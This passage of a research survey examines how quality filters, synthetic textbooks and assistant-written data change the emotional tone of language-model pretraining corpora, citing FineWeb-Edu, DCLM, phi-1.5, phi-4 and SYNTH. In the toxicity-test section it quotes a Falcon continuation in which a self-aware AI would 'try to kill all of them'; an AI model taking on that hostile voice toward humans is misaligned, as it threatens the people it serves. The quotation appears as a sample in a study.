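The filter rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages with at least 3. This removed about 91% of the text, leaving 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, the filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The threshold of 3 was a compromise, because stricter filtering made models worse at other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the likely ending of an everyday scene.

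To see how the topics had changed, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 pages from each corpus, grouped them by similarity and had a language model name the groups. Education and teaching grew most noticeably, and history, culture and politics also grew. The groups that shrank included business, finance and law; places, travel and real estate; and entertainment, film and theatre.

FineWeb had probably lost some emotional text before any classifier scored it. Its cleaning rules delete a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens. They are meant to remove menus and keyword lists, but they could also remove song lyrics, which have short lines, few full stops and a repeated chorus. Many poems also have short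 lines and few full stops. It is unknown how many songs and poems the rules removed.

### A Reddit forum as the standard

A quality classifier can favour text that is not encyclopedic. The one in *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called the DCLM classifier, has the same basic design as the GPT-3 filter but different positive examples. Half of its roughly 400,000 training documents are random web text. The other half, the positive examples, come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the positive examples are mostly questions and answers on many topics, with little encyclopedic or bookish prose.

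The researchers tried several sets of positive examples, each time keeping the top-scoring 10% of pages and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them. On their main group of benchmarks, the model scored 41.0 with the Reddit posts and instructions, 37.5 with a mixture like GPT-3's, and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. Adding Wikipedia, books and other traditional sources to the filtered text made small models slightly worse (29.9 instead of 31.1), although it improved models trained on C4. So even a developer who cares only about benchmarks has no strong reason to use Wikipedia as the standard for quality.

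*Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format and gives the percentage of each type before and after filtering with the two classifiers. The table shows these percentages for selected types. The keep ratio is the rate at which a filter keeps pages of one type divided by the rate at which it keeps all other pages. It is calculated from the percentages as in the first section.

| Type of page | Before | FineWeb-Edu | Keep ratio | DCLM | Keep ratio |
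|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 0.65 | 26.0 | 1.2 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.51 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

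Blogs, comments and creative writing are likely places to find people's feelings. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reduces the share of all three, while the DCLM classifier increases it. The share of creative writing nearly triples under the DCLM classifier, perhaps because OpenHermes contains stories written on request, though that is a guess. The FineWeb-Edu classifier cuts entertainment much more than fiction. Much of the entertainment it removes may be film listings and celebrity news, which are not especially emotional.

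Creative writing can make up a larger share of the data after filtering even when the filter removes most of it. If the DCLM figures hold at a 10% cut-off, the filter keeps about 28% of the creative writing. As with other filters, the loss matters mainly for rare kinds of writing.

The two classifiers also tend to select different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, compares their selections from one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to each selection, only 368 were the same. Its developers therefore combined classifiers, and so did IBM. For *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), IBM researchers used the DCLM classifier together with a new one, whose positive examples were 190,000 machine-written textbooks, blog posts and stories and only 10,000 real web pages with high educational grades. Human writing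 thus had to resemble a language model's writing to score well on the new classifier. But the combined filters kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, many times more than FineWeb-Edu, so they could change the mix of text much less.

GneissWeb also removes pages that a readability formula scores as too hard to read. The score rises with the number of words per sentence and is meant to catch convoluted text. But an angry or grief-stricken post with no full stops counts as one long sentence, so it can also score as too hard to read.

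*Organize the Web* also reports figures that help explain why classifiers differ so much. It uses RegMix, a method that trains many small models on different mixtures of text to predict the best mixture for a given test. The best mixture for MMLU contains 16.8% academic writing and 0.1% sports. The best mixture for HellaSwag, which uses everyday scenes, contains 1.9% academic writing and 12.3% sports, and personal blogs rise to 31.5%. Creative writing falls from 1.9% of the raw text to 0.4% for MMLU and 1.0% for HellaSwag. "Quality" in this field mostly means usefulness for a chosen set of tests. A test that rewarded convincing grief or delight would presumably lead to a different mixture, but developers do not normally select data with such a test.

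### Grading criteria that count against emotional text

Some developers state their preferences more openly. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (Tan and Wang, 2024) describes a small model trained mainly on "expository" prose. Two human judges read 385 samples from each candidate dataset and answered yes or no on three attributes. A sample earned two points for explaining something well and one for clean formatting, and lost two for toxic content. One question for the first attribute was whether the text was meant to inform "rather than to persuade or entertain". A good short story would probably get one point out of three, while a dull but clear manual would get all three.

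Tan and Wang also avoided forums, film subtitles and news because they wanted text that would not go out of date. Their corpus was still less dry than you would expect from their criteria. They scored whole datasets instead of filtering individual pages, and 40% of the corpus was general web text. Another 7% came from old public-domain books, including fiction, which they added partly to make the model more creative.

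For *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA researchers had annotators sort 25,000 Common Crawl pages into high, medium and low quality, then trained a classifier on the labels. The definition of quality mostly concerns grammar, coherence and useful content, but any page with lewd, profane or toxic language is "de facto low quality", however well written. This makes the classifier partly a toxicity filter, unlike the two classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier modelled on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, which let most harmful text through.

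The same annotators also labelled the type of text. Under their instructions, persuasive text, which includes advertisements and propaganda, typically uses "emotive words", while explanatory articles have a professional style and give information for its own sake. Parmar and colleagues then applied their classifiers to more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. Explanatory articles and news had the largest shares of high-quality pages, while pages from online communities were mostly low-quality.

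However, the "sensitive subjects" category, which includes war and protest, had the third-largest share of high-quality pages of any topic, even though it also scored high on toxicity. Most of these pages were news articles. A corpus filtered in this way would still contain plenty of death, fear and anger, but described more often by reporters than by the people affected. Its emotional language might become more distant while its valence hardly changed.

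### The same page in Wikipedia style

Figures for topics and formats can't separate a page's subject from its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) changed the style and tried to keep the content fixed. They used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. The rewrites had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with two educational classifiers from NVIDIA that were trained on grades from other language models.

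| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or lower and reached the threshold of 3 after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7% instead of 6%. The higher figure may include pages that started between 2 and 3, or it may be the figure for the Mixtral classifier. Either number is large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb that passes the filter without rewriting. Still, more than nine in ten low-scoring pages also failed when rewritten in Wikipedia style, so a page's subject matters more to these classifiers than its style.

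Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 pages from each with FineWeb-Edu. Science was among the highest-scoring areas, as expected. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26 areas. In "Books and Literature", the 25th percentile of the rewritten pages was almost as high as the median of the originals.

Two of their examples show how rewriting affects emotional text. In one, a blogger writes "I'm enjoying my Haiku series a bit too much lol" and invites replies. The rewritten version begins "The author expresses their enjoyment of writing haiku", and the score rises from −0.04 to 1.79. In the other, a delighted review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea becomes an account of what "a user" thought of it, and the score rises from 0.52 to 2.76. If Penedo and colleagues' rounding applies, 2.76 counts as 3 and the tea review enters the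 corpus. Both rewrites still state that someone felt pleasure, but they drop the first-person voice, the laughter and the exclamation mark. A model could learn from such pages to represent enjoyment, but they give it fewer examples of someone expressing it.

The test does not prove that emotional tone by itself lowers a score, because rewriting also added headings, tidied the grammar and removed chatter, and any of these could account for the rise. The score of a page about coding secret messages in binary, which already read like a lesson, hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.15 after). To isolate the effect of emotion, someone would have to rewrite pages with more or less feeling while keeping their formality and layout the same.

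Part of the preference for encyclopedic text comes from the language model that grades the pages, and the small classifier learns it from those grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students grade each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The pages were the ones whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

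### Signs of emotional change in FineWeb-Edu

No published study seems to have run an emotion or sentiment classifier on the text that a quality classifier keeps and the text it drops. The closest evidence from trained models comes from Penedo and colleagues, who compared the perplexity of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu across many kinds of text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each actual next token, so lower is better. On Reddit posts, perplexity was 23.8 for the FineWeb model and 29.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model, so this mean probability was about a fifth lower for the FineWeb-Edu model. On a forum for men who describe themselves as "love-shy", the perplexities were 28.2 and 33.4.

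Perplexity rose most on Twitter. It nearly doubled on a sample of tweets in white-aligned English (98.5 to 192.4) and more than doubled on one in African American English (246.9 to 575.1). Educational filtering thus seems to add to the losses that Deas and colleagues found in the corpora themselves. On books, perplexity rose only from 22.1 to 24.0, so the FineWeb-Edu model lost much less on long, edited prose, some of it fiction, than on casual writing. It did better than the FineWeb model on scientific papers.

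These numbers reflect slang, spelling and subject matter as well as emotion. Wikipedia articles show the effect of subject alone, because they are formal whatever their topic. Perplexity rose from 13.7 to 19.0 on articles about the arts and entertainment, and fell from 12.7 to 9.9 on articles about mathematics. Some of the increase on Reddit and Twitter must likewise come from subject matter rather than emotion.

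Penedo and colleagues also looked at which words tend to appear on the same pages as words for gender, age and religion, using a sample of about 10 billion tokens from each corpus. In FineWeb, "woman" tends to appear with words such as "life", "love", "dating" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, it tends to appear with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family", while the list for "man" includes "war" and "king". The associations in FineWeb-Edu seem to be less about romance and more about health and history. However, some of the romantic words in FineWeb may not express feeling, because words for religions often appear there with "dating" and "singles", which suggests that many of the pages were advertisements for dating sites.

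## Base models trained on synthetic textbooks

A developer can have a language model write textbooks instead of searching the web for text that resembles them. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced this method in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) with phi-1, a small model for Python code. They argued that ordinary code files make poor teaching material because many depend on other files or contain hardly any reasoning. They trained phi-1 on about 6 billion tokens of real code that a classifier had selected for educational value, and on less than a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A short final stage used 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

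The main difficulty in generating synthetic textbooks is variety. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that a model asked repeatedly for a textbook will keep producing much the same one, because it follows the most probable path. They therefore varied the topic and intended audience between requests, which changes the subject matter but not the mood. One of their samples begins "To begin, let us define singular and nonsingular matrices", in a patient voice that would suit any other topic.

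Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, extended the recipe from code to general knowledge with phi-1.5, a model of 1.3 billion parameters:

1. They selected 20,000 topics for teaching common sense and knowledge of the world, including science, daily activities and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and feel).
2. They prompted a language model for textbook-like text on these topics, and put samples of web text into the prompts for variety.
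3. The generated text came to about 20 billion tokens, to which they added phi-1's 7 billion. The 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only part that no machine had written.
4. They trained phi-1.5 on 150 billion tokens in all, 80% of them from the new text, so the model went through that text about six times.

Human-written code thus made up roughly 17% of phi-1.5's training data, and almost all of the prose was machine-generated. The web samples appeared only in the generator's prompts. A furious forum post might have led the generator to write a passage about anger, but the post itself was not in phi-1.5's training data.

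Other versions of the recipe use prompts for the same kind of writing. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the researchers drew random keywords from Common Crawl and prompted a generator such as Mistral-7B to write chapters or tutorials with clear explanations, definitions, examples and perhaps exercises. Such prompts give the generator little reason to write in anger or grief.

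### Three models with different data

Li and colleagues also trained two variants of phi-1.5 with the same architecture but different data. The table shows each model's approximate mix of training text and its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests. SIQA contains questions about social situations, including how the people in them would feel. HellaSwag, discussed in the previous section, covers everyday scenes.

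| Model | New synthetic text | Filtered web text | Code data | SIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 80% | none | 20% | 52.6 | 47.6 |
| phi-1.5-web | 40% | 40% | 20% | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| phi-1.5-web-only | none | 80% | 20% | 41.4 | 47.8 |

The two models trained on synthetic text did much better on SIQA, where guessing would score about 33. Textbook training therefore seems to have helped with something close to recognising emotion, which makes sense because the textbooks covered theory of mind. Adding web text to the textbooks changed the scores little on either test.

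Differences in the training data limit this comparison. The web text had passed an educational filter like phi-1's, and most of it came from a web corpus of which phi-1.5-web-only used only 15%. The experiment therefore compares machine-written lessons with the most lesson-like part of the web, and a model trained on unfiltered pages might have differed more. Phi-1.5-web also trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5.

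*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models short descriptions of situations and asked them to choose the resulting emotion from five answers. Phi-2, the successor of phi-1.5, scored 0.21, between TinyLlama (0.24) and Falcon-7B Instruct (0.15). All three were more or less guessing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.73. Because the test was too hard for the small models, their scores can't show how training data affected their ability to recognize emotions.

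Neither test involves writing. The three phi variants would have suited a study of emotional register, which could have given each the same story openings, collected a few thousand continuations, and run one emotion classifier over all of them. Li and colleagues reported no such comparison.

### Toxicity tests and sample completions

"Textbooks Are All You Need II" tested phi-1.5 for toxicity with 86 prompts written to provoke bad answers from a base model, and graded the answers by hand. Phi-1.5 passed on 47 prompts, failed on 34 and did not understand 4 (one prompt is missing from the count). Llama 2 7B failed on 54 and did not understand 13, and Falcon-7B failed on 50 and did not understand 17, which leaves 19 passes each. Among the prompts each model understood, phi-1.5 failed on 42%, compared with 74% for Llama 2 and 72% for Falcon, so its advantage does not come from misunderstanding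 the prompts.

These differences are probably too large to be due to chance, even with so few prompts, but their cause is uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute them to the absence of web data, but Llama 2 and Falcon are also five times as large as phi-1.5 and differ from it in many ways besides the source of their text. Phi-1.5-web-only would have been the fair comparison, but the 86-prompt results do not include it. A second test used 6,541 sentences about 13 demographic groups from ToxiGen and measured the probability each model assigned to the toxic sentences relative to the harmless ones. The models did not write anything in this test, so it provides little evidence about register.

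One prompt allows a direct comparison of emotional tone. It is an unfinished sentence in which an AI that has just become self-aware, after years of taking orders from humans, is about to say what it would do first. In Falcon's continuation, the AI would "try to kill all of them", starting with those most responsible for its existence. In Llama 2's, it would "figure out what the hell I was". Both models then repeated their last sentence over and over. In Phi-1.5's continuation, the AI would try to understand the motives behind the orders. The model then defined theory of mind, explained why it matters for empathy, gave an example and finished with a paragraph that begins "In conclusion".

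Falcon's text is hostile, and Llama 2's is bewildered, with a mild oath. The phi-1.5 text stays calm throughout, even when an order the AI thought was harmless hurts someone. The AI expresses no guilt or alarm and instead draws a lesson about empathy. Because the text uses many words about feelings but conveys very little emotion, a word count like those in the first section might rate it as more emotional than Llama 2's reply.

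The comparison uses only one completion per model, which Li and colleagues printed because it illustrates their point. The training data's subject matter may have affected the completions as much as its tone, since a model trained on lessons about theory of mind has an obvious way to continue a sentence about an AI and humans. The comparison is still the closest thing in the paper to a test of register, and other samples fit the same pattern.

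In one example, phi-1.5 was given a prompt about a man called Sebastien, who is in London in July, where it is raining and he feels gloomy. The model keeps up the gloom for two sentences, then describes Sebastien's career and the sights he plans to see. It ends by saying that there is "always something to look forward to, even in the midst of a storm". The first two sentences show that the model could represent sadness, but it soon moved to consolation.

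Two phi-1.5 reviews of a badly made video game suggest that anger was hard to get even on request. The polite review calls the game "a terrible experience". The rude one is hardly ruder, calling it "a waste of time and money" and saying that the developers should have done a better job. Enthusiasm came more easily. A sample tweet about gravitational waves invites everyone to celebrate an "incredible scientific achievement". These samples suggest a mostly pleasant and moderate register, with cheerfulness as its strongest emotion. However, a model of this size writes clumsily in any tone, and so few samples can't show how often phi-1.5 would write something else.

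### Phi-4 and the return of web text

According to *It's All Training* (2026), using the textbook as the single template for synthetic data made models vulnerable to a loss of surface diversity, and Microsoft's later Phi models brought back selected web text. Cost was also a problem. The data company DatologyAI reported in 2025 that rephrasing web pages as summaries worked nearly as well as Cosmopedia, an open reproduction of the phi-1.5 recipe, and was much cheaper.

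In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a 14-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. They generated 50 broad types of synthetic data, many of them exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. In some workflows, a model criticised and revised its own drafts using criteria for reasoning and factual accuracy. The final mixture was as follows:

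| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, some of it synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic texts, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Excluding code, machines wrote about 69% of the training text. Much of this share comes from repetition. The corpus contained more than twice as many distinct tokens of web text as of synthetic text and rewrites combined, but phi-4 was trained on each synthetic document about 14 times and each web page about once. These pass counts are the values of $r(x)$ in the first section's formula.

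Abdin and colleagues kept the web text for its facts. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, it beat the previous Phi model on most benchmarks but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. When web rewrites made up half of the data, the drop was 7.7 points. Generated text can therefore leave out much of what is on the web without hurting most benchmark scores. It could also leave out rare kinds of emotional writing, and the report's tests would not detect the loss because they cover mathematics, science, code, facts, instruction following and safety.

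They also found that their web classifiers favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so they built a separate process to add more good pages on the arts, history, travel, culture and entertainment. This may have restored some of the subjects people write about with feeling, but the added pages were not necessarily emotional in tone.

Phi-4's safety results are a reason not to generalise from phi-1.5. When GPT-4o simulated conversations that invited models to continue harmful text, 3.6% of phi-4's responses were at least moderately harmful, compared with 1.3% for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Phi-4 had already gone through post-training, so the figure describes the finished assistant, not the base model. It does show that training largely on synthetic data doesn't guarantee harmless output.

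### Models of 2025 and 2026

The French company PleIAs removed even the human-written code that remained in phi-1.5's training data. Its corpus SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens, which small language models generated mainly from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* describes the models trained on SYNTH. The largest has 13 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active at a time. The models have no separate post-training, because the pretraining text already includes questions, answers, reasoning and refusals.

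To vary the questions, PleIAs drew random constraints for each one, covering its type, complexity, language, the kind of user, the style of asking, and whether it has a good answer at all, but not its mood. SYNTH also includes more than textbook material. The release post, *SYNTH* (2025), lists conversations and creative writing among its tasks. The creative writing is partly inspired by the Oulipo, a French literary group known for writing under strict rules, and a typical task is to write a text without the letter "e". Such exercises train control over form, and a model could do them perfectly without expressing any strong emotion.

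SYNTH also scores well by the standards described in the previous section. In a sample of 100 documents per corpus, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it an average score of 2.23, compared with 1.21 for FineWeb and 1.64 for Wikipedia itself. If developers apply such a filter to a mixture of human-written and machine-written text, it will probably favour the machine-written text.

Synthetic textbooks can also replace human-written books late in training. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 686,000 textbooks (32 billion tokens) and used them in place of natural books in a midtraining mixture. Benchmark scores rose by an average of 1.09 points. If the replaced books included novels, the training data lost some of its richest emotional prose, and benchmarks of this kind would not have shown the effect.

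Published evaluations of these models mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, factual accuracy and the use of software tools. The evidence on their creative or emotional writing is mostly users' impressions, which conflict. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, writes that Phi models do very well on benchmarks but disappoint in practice. He suspects that OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models in a similar way, partly because their knowledge is strong in science and weak in popular culture. But OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes training on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge and a filter for harmful content, which would fit either a synthetic corpus or a strictly filtered one.

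Goedecke thinks that companies that release their models' weights are drawn to synthetic textbooks for safety. Many people who fine-tune small models want them for erotic role play, and a model that has never seen such text should be harder to adapt. The maker of *Phi lthy4*, a version of phi-4 fine-tuned for role play, had the opposite experience, finding that it wrote "quite uniquely", and suggested that phi-4's pretraining had contained few of the stock phrases that other models rely on. This is one person's opinion of their own product, but if it is right, a textbook-trained model can still learn to write with feeling from a modest amount of further training.

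### How an assistant's tone reaches a base model

Li and colleagues gave phi-1.5 no instruction tuning or training on human preferences, so it is a base model by the usual definition. But GPT-3.5, the assistant that wrote phi-1's textbooks, had already had both, and a model that learns to predict an assistant's text also learns the assistant's habits. Phi-1.5 could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to the exercises and answers in its textbooks. In one sample chat, it advises the user to be "mindful of our thoughts and emotions" and to align them with "our goals and values", phrasing that is typical of assistants but uncommon among people on the web.

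For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues deliberately rewrote facts from web forums in the style of a language model. They reason that a model trained on a fact only from forums will assign it a low probability in a chat, because forums and chats differ so much in style. The rewriting is meant to make the facts easier for the model to retrieve, but it would also remove the irritation, jokes and excitement of the original posts.

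PleIAs provides the best evidence that behaviour passes from an assistant to a new model through pretraining text alone. It trained the same 600-million-parameter architecture on Wikipedia, on educational PDFs and on SYNTH. The first two models gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions only after post-training, while the SYNTH model did so without it. Refusals also carried over. A fifth of SYNTH's knowledge questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the largest SYNTH model declined to describe 67% of the Wikipedia subjects that were not in SYNTH's seed articles, while a comparable web-trained assistant declined 7%.

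PleIAs used another model to split the SYNTH models' answers into separate factual claims. That model sometimes mistakenly extracted the claim that "the speaker is afraid", presumably because some refusals opened with phrases such as "I'm afraid I don't know", which use "afraid" out of politeness.

PleIAs fine-tuned smaller models on 133 million tokens of examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used those models to generate the corpus, which is about 600 times as large as the examples. Any habit of tone that the smaller models picked up from Gemini could therefore recur throughout the corpus.

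How much of the inherited tone appears in a given reply should depend on the prompt. Let $\lambda$ be the machine-written share of the training text, and let $s(h)$ and $w(h)$ be the frequencies of an opening $h$ in machine-written and human text. A model that fitted its data perfectly would continue the opening as machine-written text with probability

$$\frac{\lambda\, s(h)}{\lambda\, s(h) + (1-\lambda)\, w(h)}.$$

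At phi-4's share of 0.69, an opening that is equally common in both kinds of text gets a machine-like continuation 69% of the time. If the opening of a furious letter is 100 times rarer in the machine-written text, that probability falls to about 2%, and the letter continues much as a person would have written it. Even if people had written only 5% of the corpus, the probability would be 16%. But if $\lambda$ is 1, the probability is 1 for every opening, however angry.

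Real models only approximate this formula, and small ones do so poorly. It still suggests that synthetic text, like filtering, mainly changes a model's default tone, as long as some human text of the right kind remains. Phi-1.5 was trained on almost no human prose, which may be why its rude review was so mild.

These models could be calm because textbooks are a calm genre, or because the assistants that write them may be calm in any genre. Phi-1.5's samples can't separate the two causes. One test would be to have an assistant write furious letters and love poems instead of lessons, train a model on them, and see whether its writing still differs from people's. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), models that learned to identify emotions from machine-written examples did poorly on human writing, which hints that the difference would remain.

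## The emotional tone of machine-written training text

Textbooks are calm whether a person or a model writes them, so a fairer test of a language model's tone compares its text with human text of the same kind. Researchers have compared the two in news, student essays, social media posts and conversations between doctors and patients. None of these studies examined a pretraining corpus, but most tested assistants, which developers also use to write synthetic training data.

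Machine-written text can differ from human text in its average tone, its range, or both. Suppose readers rate the emotional intensity of letters from 1 to 7, and half of the human letters score 2 and half score 6. If a model writes only letters that score 4, they match the human average but have no range. If it writes only letters that score 5, the average is also too high. For a base model trained on these letters, the loss of range is more serious than a shift in the average, because the training data lacks the calmest and angriest letters.

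### News from base models

*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) compared about 13,000 *New York Times* articles with text from six base models of 2023, namely Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and wrote the rest. The articles were newer than the models, so no model could have memorised them. An emotion classifier then gave each paragraph one of seven labels. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs with each label.

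| Label | Human | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.2 | 53.7–56.6 |
| Fear | 10.8 | 8.3–9.3 |
| Disgust | 9.4 | 7.2–8.3 |
| Anger | 8.0 | 6.1–7.7 |
| Sadness | 8.5 | 8.8–9.7 |
| Joy | 8.3 | 8.5–9.8 |
| Surprise | 2.9 | 2.7–3.5 |

The models' news paragraphs were slightly more often neutral or sad than the human ones, and less often fearful, disgusted or angry. Sadness, fear, disgust and anger together account for 36.7% of the human paragraphs and 32% to 34% of the generated ones.

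These percentages describe average tone, but they also allow a rough estimate of range. If $p_i$ is the share of label $i$, the effective number of labels is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The measure of variety in the emotion labels equals 7 if all labels are equally common and 1 if every paragraph has the same label. It is 4.6 for the human paragraphs and between 4.2 and 4.5 for the models', so the mix of emotions narrowed only a little. The labels can't show whether the most intense paragraphs within each emotion disappeared, but other features of the text did lose their extremes. Of the human sentences, 12% had more than 40 words, compared with only 4% to 5% of the models', and all six models used a less varied vocabulary.

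Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that removing toxic text from LLaMA's training data may have caused some of the difference. That would fit the effects of toxicity filters described earlier, but it can't explain all of the difference. The share of fearful paragraphs rose from 8.7% for the smallest LLaMA to 9.3% for the largest, although the developers prepared the training data for all four models in the same way.

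Another likely cause is how the researchers sampled text from the models. They used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even likelier, and excluded the least likely words. When there are two possible next words, a temperature of $\tau$ changes the odds between them from $o$ to $o^{1/\tau}$. If one of them would turn a paragraph fearful and has a probability of 10%, a temperature of 0.7 lowers that probability to about 4%. A model that had learned exactly how often text should be fearful would therefore still produce too little fearful text. Developers who generate training data with similar settings would pass this shortage on to the next model.

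The comparison also isn't quite fair to the models, because the journalists knew the whole story when they wrote their opening paragraphs, and a headline may not reveal the most frightening part.

### Essays and patients

Later findings don't all show that machine-written prose is emotionally flat. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies, more than half of which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Studies that measured sentiment consistently found generated text more neutral than human text, but results on emotion were mixed. For instance, generated hotel reviews were more emotional than real ones. Word choice may explain some of this, since "hate" and "felt sick" were rarer in machine-written text, while "incredibly polite" was more common.

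Assistants can also add emotional words to text people have already written. Abdulhai and colleagues had three assistants revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. When asked for a general revision, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54%, words associated with trust by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%. (The paper's introduction describes positive and negative language as roughly doubling, but these increases are smaller.) When the students revised their own essays, most of these categories changed by less than 5%.

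Some of the increase may come from denser prose. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. Emotion word lists class many adjectives as positive or negative, but not pronouns, so this change alone would raise the share of both positive and negative words. An essay could gain emotional words this way and still sound less personal. In one example, a student explains the idea of self-driving cars with a joking reference to *Back to the Future*. The model's version refers to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement", which sounds more dramatic but no longer like a student.

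Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how much the essays varied in meaning. They represented each essay as a point in a space where essays with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction. The models' revisions therefore made the essays more alike in content, even as emotional vocabulary increased on average. It is unknown whether the essays also became more alike in emotion.

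Assistants playing patients sounded more distressed than human actors. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, used transcripts of 21 conversations in which actors played patients with breathing problems. They gave ten models a description of each patient and the doctor's lines, and had the models answer in the actor's place. The emotion classifier from the news study labelled 69.3% of the actors' answers neutral and 2.6% fearful. The models' neutral share was 18.3 percentage points lower, and their fearful share was 6.9 points higher, making it more than three times the actors' share. Disgust was also 6.9 points higher, and sadness was 5.3 points higher.

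Several things could have inflated this difference. Most of the models gave longer answers than the actors, who averaged 13 words, and a longer answer has more room for a worrying symptom. Length can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the actors' and its share of neutral answers still differed from theirs by 22 points. The classifier may also confuse emotion with subject matter. One patient's main complaint is a cough that "brings up gunk", and mentions of phlegm probably explain many of the disgust labels, including those on the actors' answers. Finally, the models could express fear only in words, but an actor can sound frightened while saying something neutral, and a transcript doesn't record tone of voice.

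Even with these reservations, the result bears on the question left open by phi-1.5, the textbook-trained model whose samples were so calm. Assistants can produce plenty of distress, perhaps too much, when a prompt asks them to play a sick person, so they are not calm in every genre.

### The same post with two tasks

The task seems to account for much of the disagreement between these studies. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) varied the task while keeping the source text the same. They collected about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit and gave them to four assistants. In one task, the model received only the post and replied to it. In the other, the researchers told the model to imagine that it was the author and continue the text. They used the same emotion classifier as the two studies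 above.

Google's Gemma 2 continued angry Reddit posts with angry text 34% of the time and fearful posts with fearful text 38% of the time. More than half of its replies to posts were neutral, whichever emotion the post expressed. Across the four models, anger and fear were generally stronger in continuations than in replies, but most of the generated text was less intense than the original posts.

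The drop in intensity is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues did not collect human replies or continuations for comparison. A person who replies to a furious post may also stay calm, and the second half of an angry rant may be milder than the first. The difference between the two tasks is more informative, because the models and posts were the same in both. An assistant replying to a post writes as itself, and its post-training rewards a measured manner. When it continues the post, it writes as the author and has the author's words to imitate.

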